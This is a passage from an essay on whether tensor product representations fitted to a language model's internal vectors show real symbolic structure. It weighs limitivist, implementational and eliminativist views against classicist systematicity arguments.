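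### A decoder that does better on fitted vectors

McCoy and colleagues' most direct evidence for limitivism comes from the full stops after complex sentences. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, a decoder trained only on the model's own vectors reconstructed the sentence with an accuracy of 0.71 from those vectors and 0.96 from vectors fitted with bidirectional roles.

McCoy and colleagues explain this by saying that GPT-OSS's vectors have an imperfect symbolic structure. The decoder learns to rely on that structure, but the imperfections cause mistakes. The fitted vectors have the same structure without the imperfections, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes. They argue that the clean structure must be present in the original vectors in some sense, or the decoder would not have learned to rely on it.

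A plainer explanation is that the decomposition network builds the fitted vector from the true sentence, so that vector would contain the word "sailor" even if GPT-OSS's vector had lost it. We therefore can't infer from the score of 0.96 how much information each original vector contains.

Fitting also averages away variation unrelated to the words' positions. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 on average when the second word is "spy" and 0 when it is "poet", but the model's predictions about the next sentence shift it by up to 0.6 either way. If the entry for "spy" falls to 0.4, a decoder that separates the two words at 0.5 will misread it as "poet". In the fitted vectors the entry is always 1 or 0, so the decoder never makes this mistake. Its accuracy would improve in the same way whether the variation was noise or something that GPT-OSS needs.

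Averaging can't be the full explanation, because syntactic roles also average away variation, and the decoder did much worse with those fits. The vectors must contain a strong component that depends on words and their linear positions, and the decoder must be using it. Both explanations are compatible with this, but they differ on whether the rest of the vector is a flaw in the symbols or other information stored alongside them. A supporter of the implementational position could accept the second view and say that the symbols are exact.

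The results from GPT-OSS's own tasks give a reason to doubt that cleaner symbols would help the model itself. It had plenty of room to improve on the syllogisms, but its accuracy with the best fitted vectors was about the same as with its own. (Its errors on syllogisms may come from later reasoning, which cleaner inputs might not fix.)

Training the sentence decoder on much more data would be a useful test. If it then reached 0.96 on the original vectors, that would show that the vectors already contained the information about each sentence and that the first decoder had failed to separate it from the rest.

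### Whether the parts are really there

Classicists, who hold that thought requires symbols with real constituents, objected to TPRs long before anyone looked for them in trained networks. In a classical expression, the parts are present whenever the whole is, and they can have effects of their own. In 1990, Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that TPRs lack constituents of this kind. Fodor returned to Smolensky's proposal in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work* (1997).

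The "cat, dog" example, whose code has the rows (2, 0) and (4, 3), illustrates their worry. The 4 is the sum of a 1 from "cat" and a 3 from "dog", but the network holds only the 4. On their view, the 1 and the 3 are a way of describing the 4, and only the 4 can affect anything else.

The edits to single constituents are a partial answer, because changing the supposed part changes the behaviour as predicted. But a network's vectors often don't determine what the parts are. If all lists have the same length, adding any vector to every first-position code and subtracting it from every second-position code leaves the vector for each list unchanged. Only the differences between codes for fillers in the same position stay fixed. Swapping one filler for another uses only such a difference, so the edit works with any of these sets of codes. It shows that the difference is real, but doesn't identify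 a unique code for "cat in first position". Lists of varying length allow fewer such changes to the codes.

Classicists also want an explanation of why a system that can represent one thing can represent related things. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table could handle all four perfectly, but unlike an analysis into a, b and R, it wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four and not just three.

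Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 to infer the rules of small artificial languages from examples. They found that it failed to behave systematically even on phrases much like those in the original tests. They tried 100 random phrases, varying which invented words stood for which colours. The model got 51 phrases right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 wrong under every assignment.

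Fodor and Pylyshyn don't discuss the TPR fits, but their argument applies to them. If a network with reusable codes and a general rule could represent aRb, it would also have what it needs to represent bRa, which is the kind of explanation they ask for. However, McCoy and colleagues' reply about new combinations undermines this explanation. If a network develops structured codes only for the pairs in its training data, it can represent bRa because bRa was one of those pairs. The reply reconciles the fits with the failures, but it makes the fits a weaker answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

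In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) restates Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma: a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a symbolic language of thought. Limitivism is meant to avoid both outcomes by treating the symbols as real but approximate. A classicist could reply that approximate symbols would explain only approximate systematicity.

Eliminativists doubt the parts for a different reason. In 2010, James McClelland and colleagues called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading", because a theory can describe behaviour roughly without matching the process that produces it. The roles that Soulos and colleagues found in their SCAN network give this view some support, because they were irregular and nothing like the tidy scheme a symbolic theory would suggest.

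### Tasks that a simple program can solve

All three positions allow good fits on tasks that a simple program can solve, so the tasks McCoy and colleagues chose can't do much to settle the disagreement. Even an eliminativist can accept that symbols describe list reversal or arithmetic well.

The positions should lead to different predictions on tasks where neural networks outperform every known symbolic algorithm, which include most natural language tasks. An eliminativist would expect a TPR to lose much of what makes the network good at such a task. A supporter of the implementational position would expect a TPR with the right fillers and roles to preserve nearly all of it. A limitivist would expect the TPR to preserve the systematic part of the behaviour and lose some of the rest. For example, it might preserve who did what to whom in a story but lose the tone.
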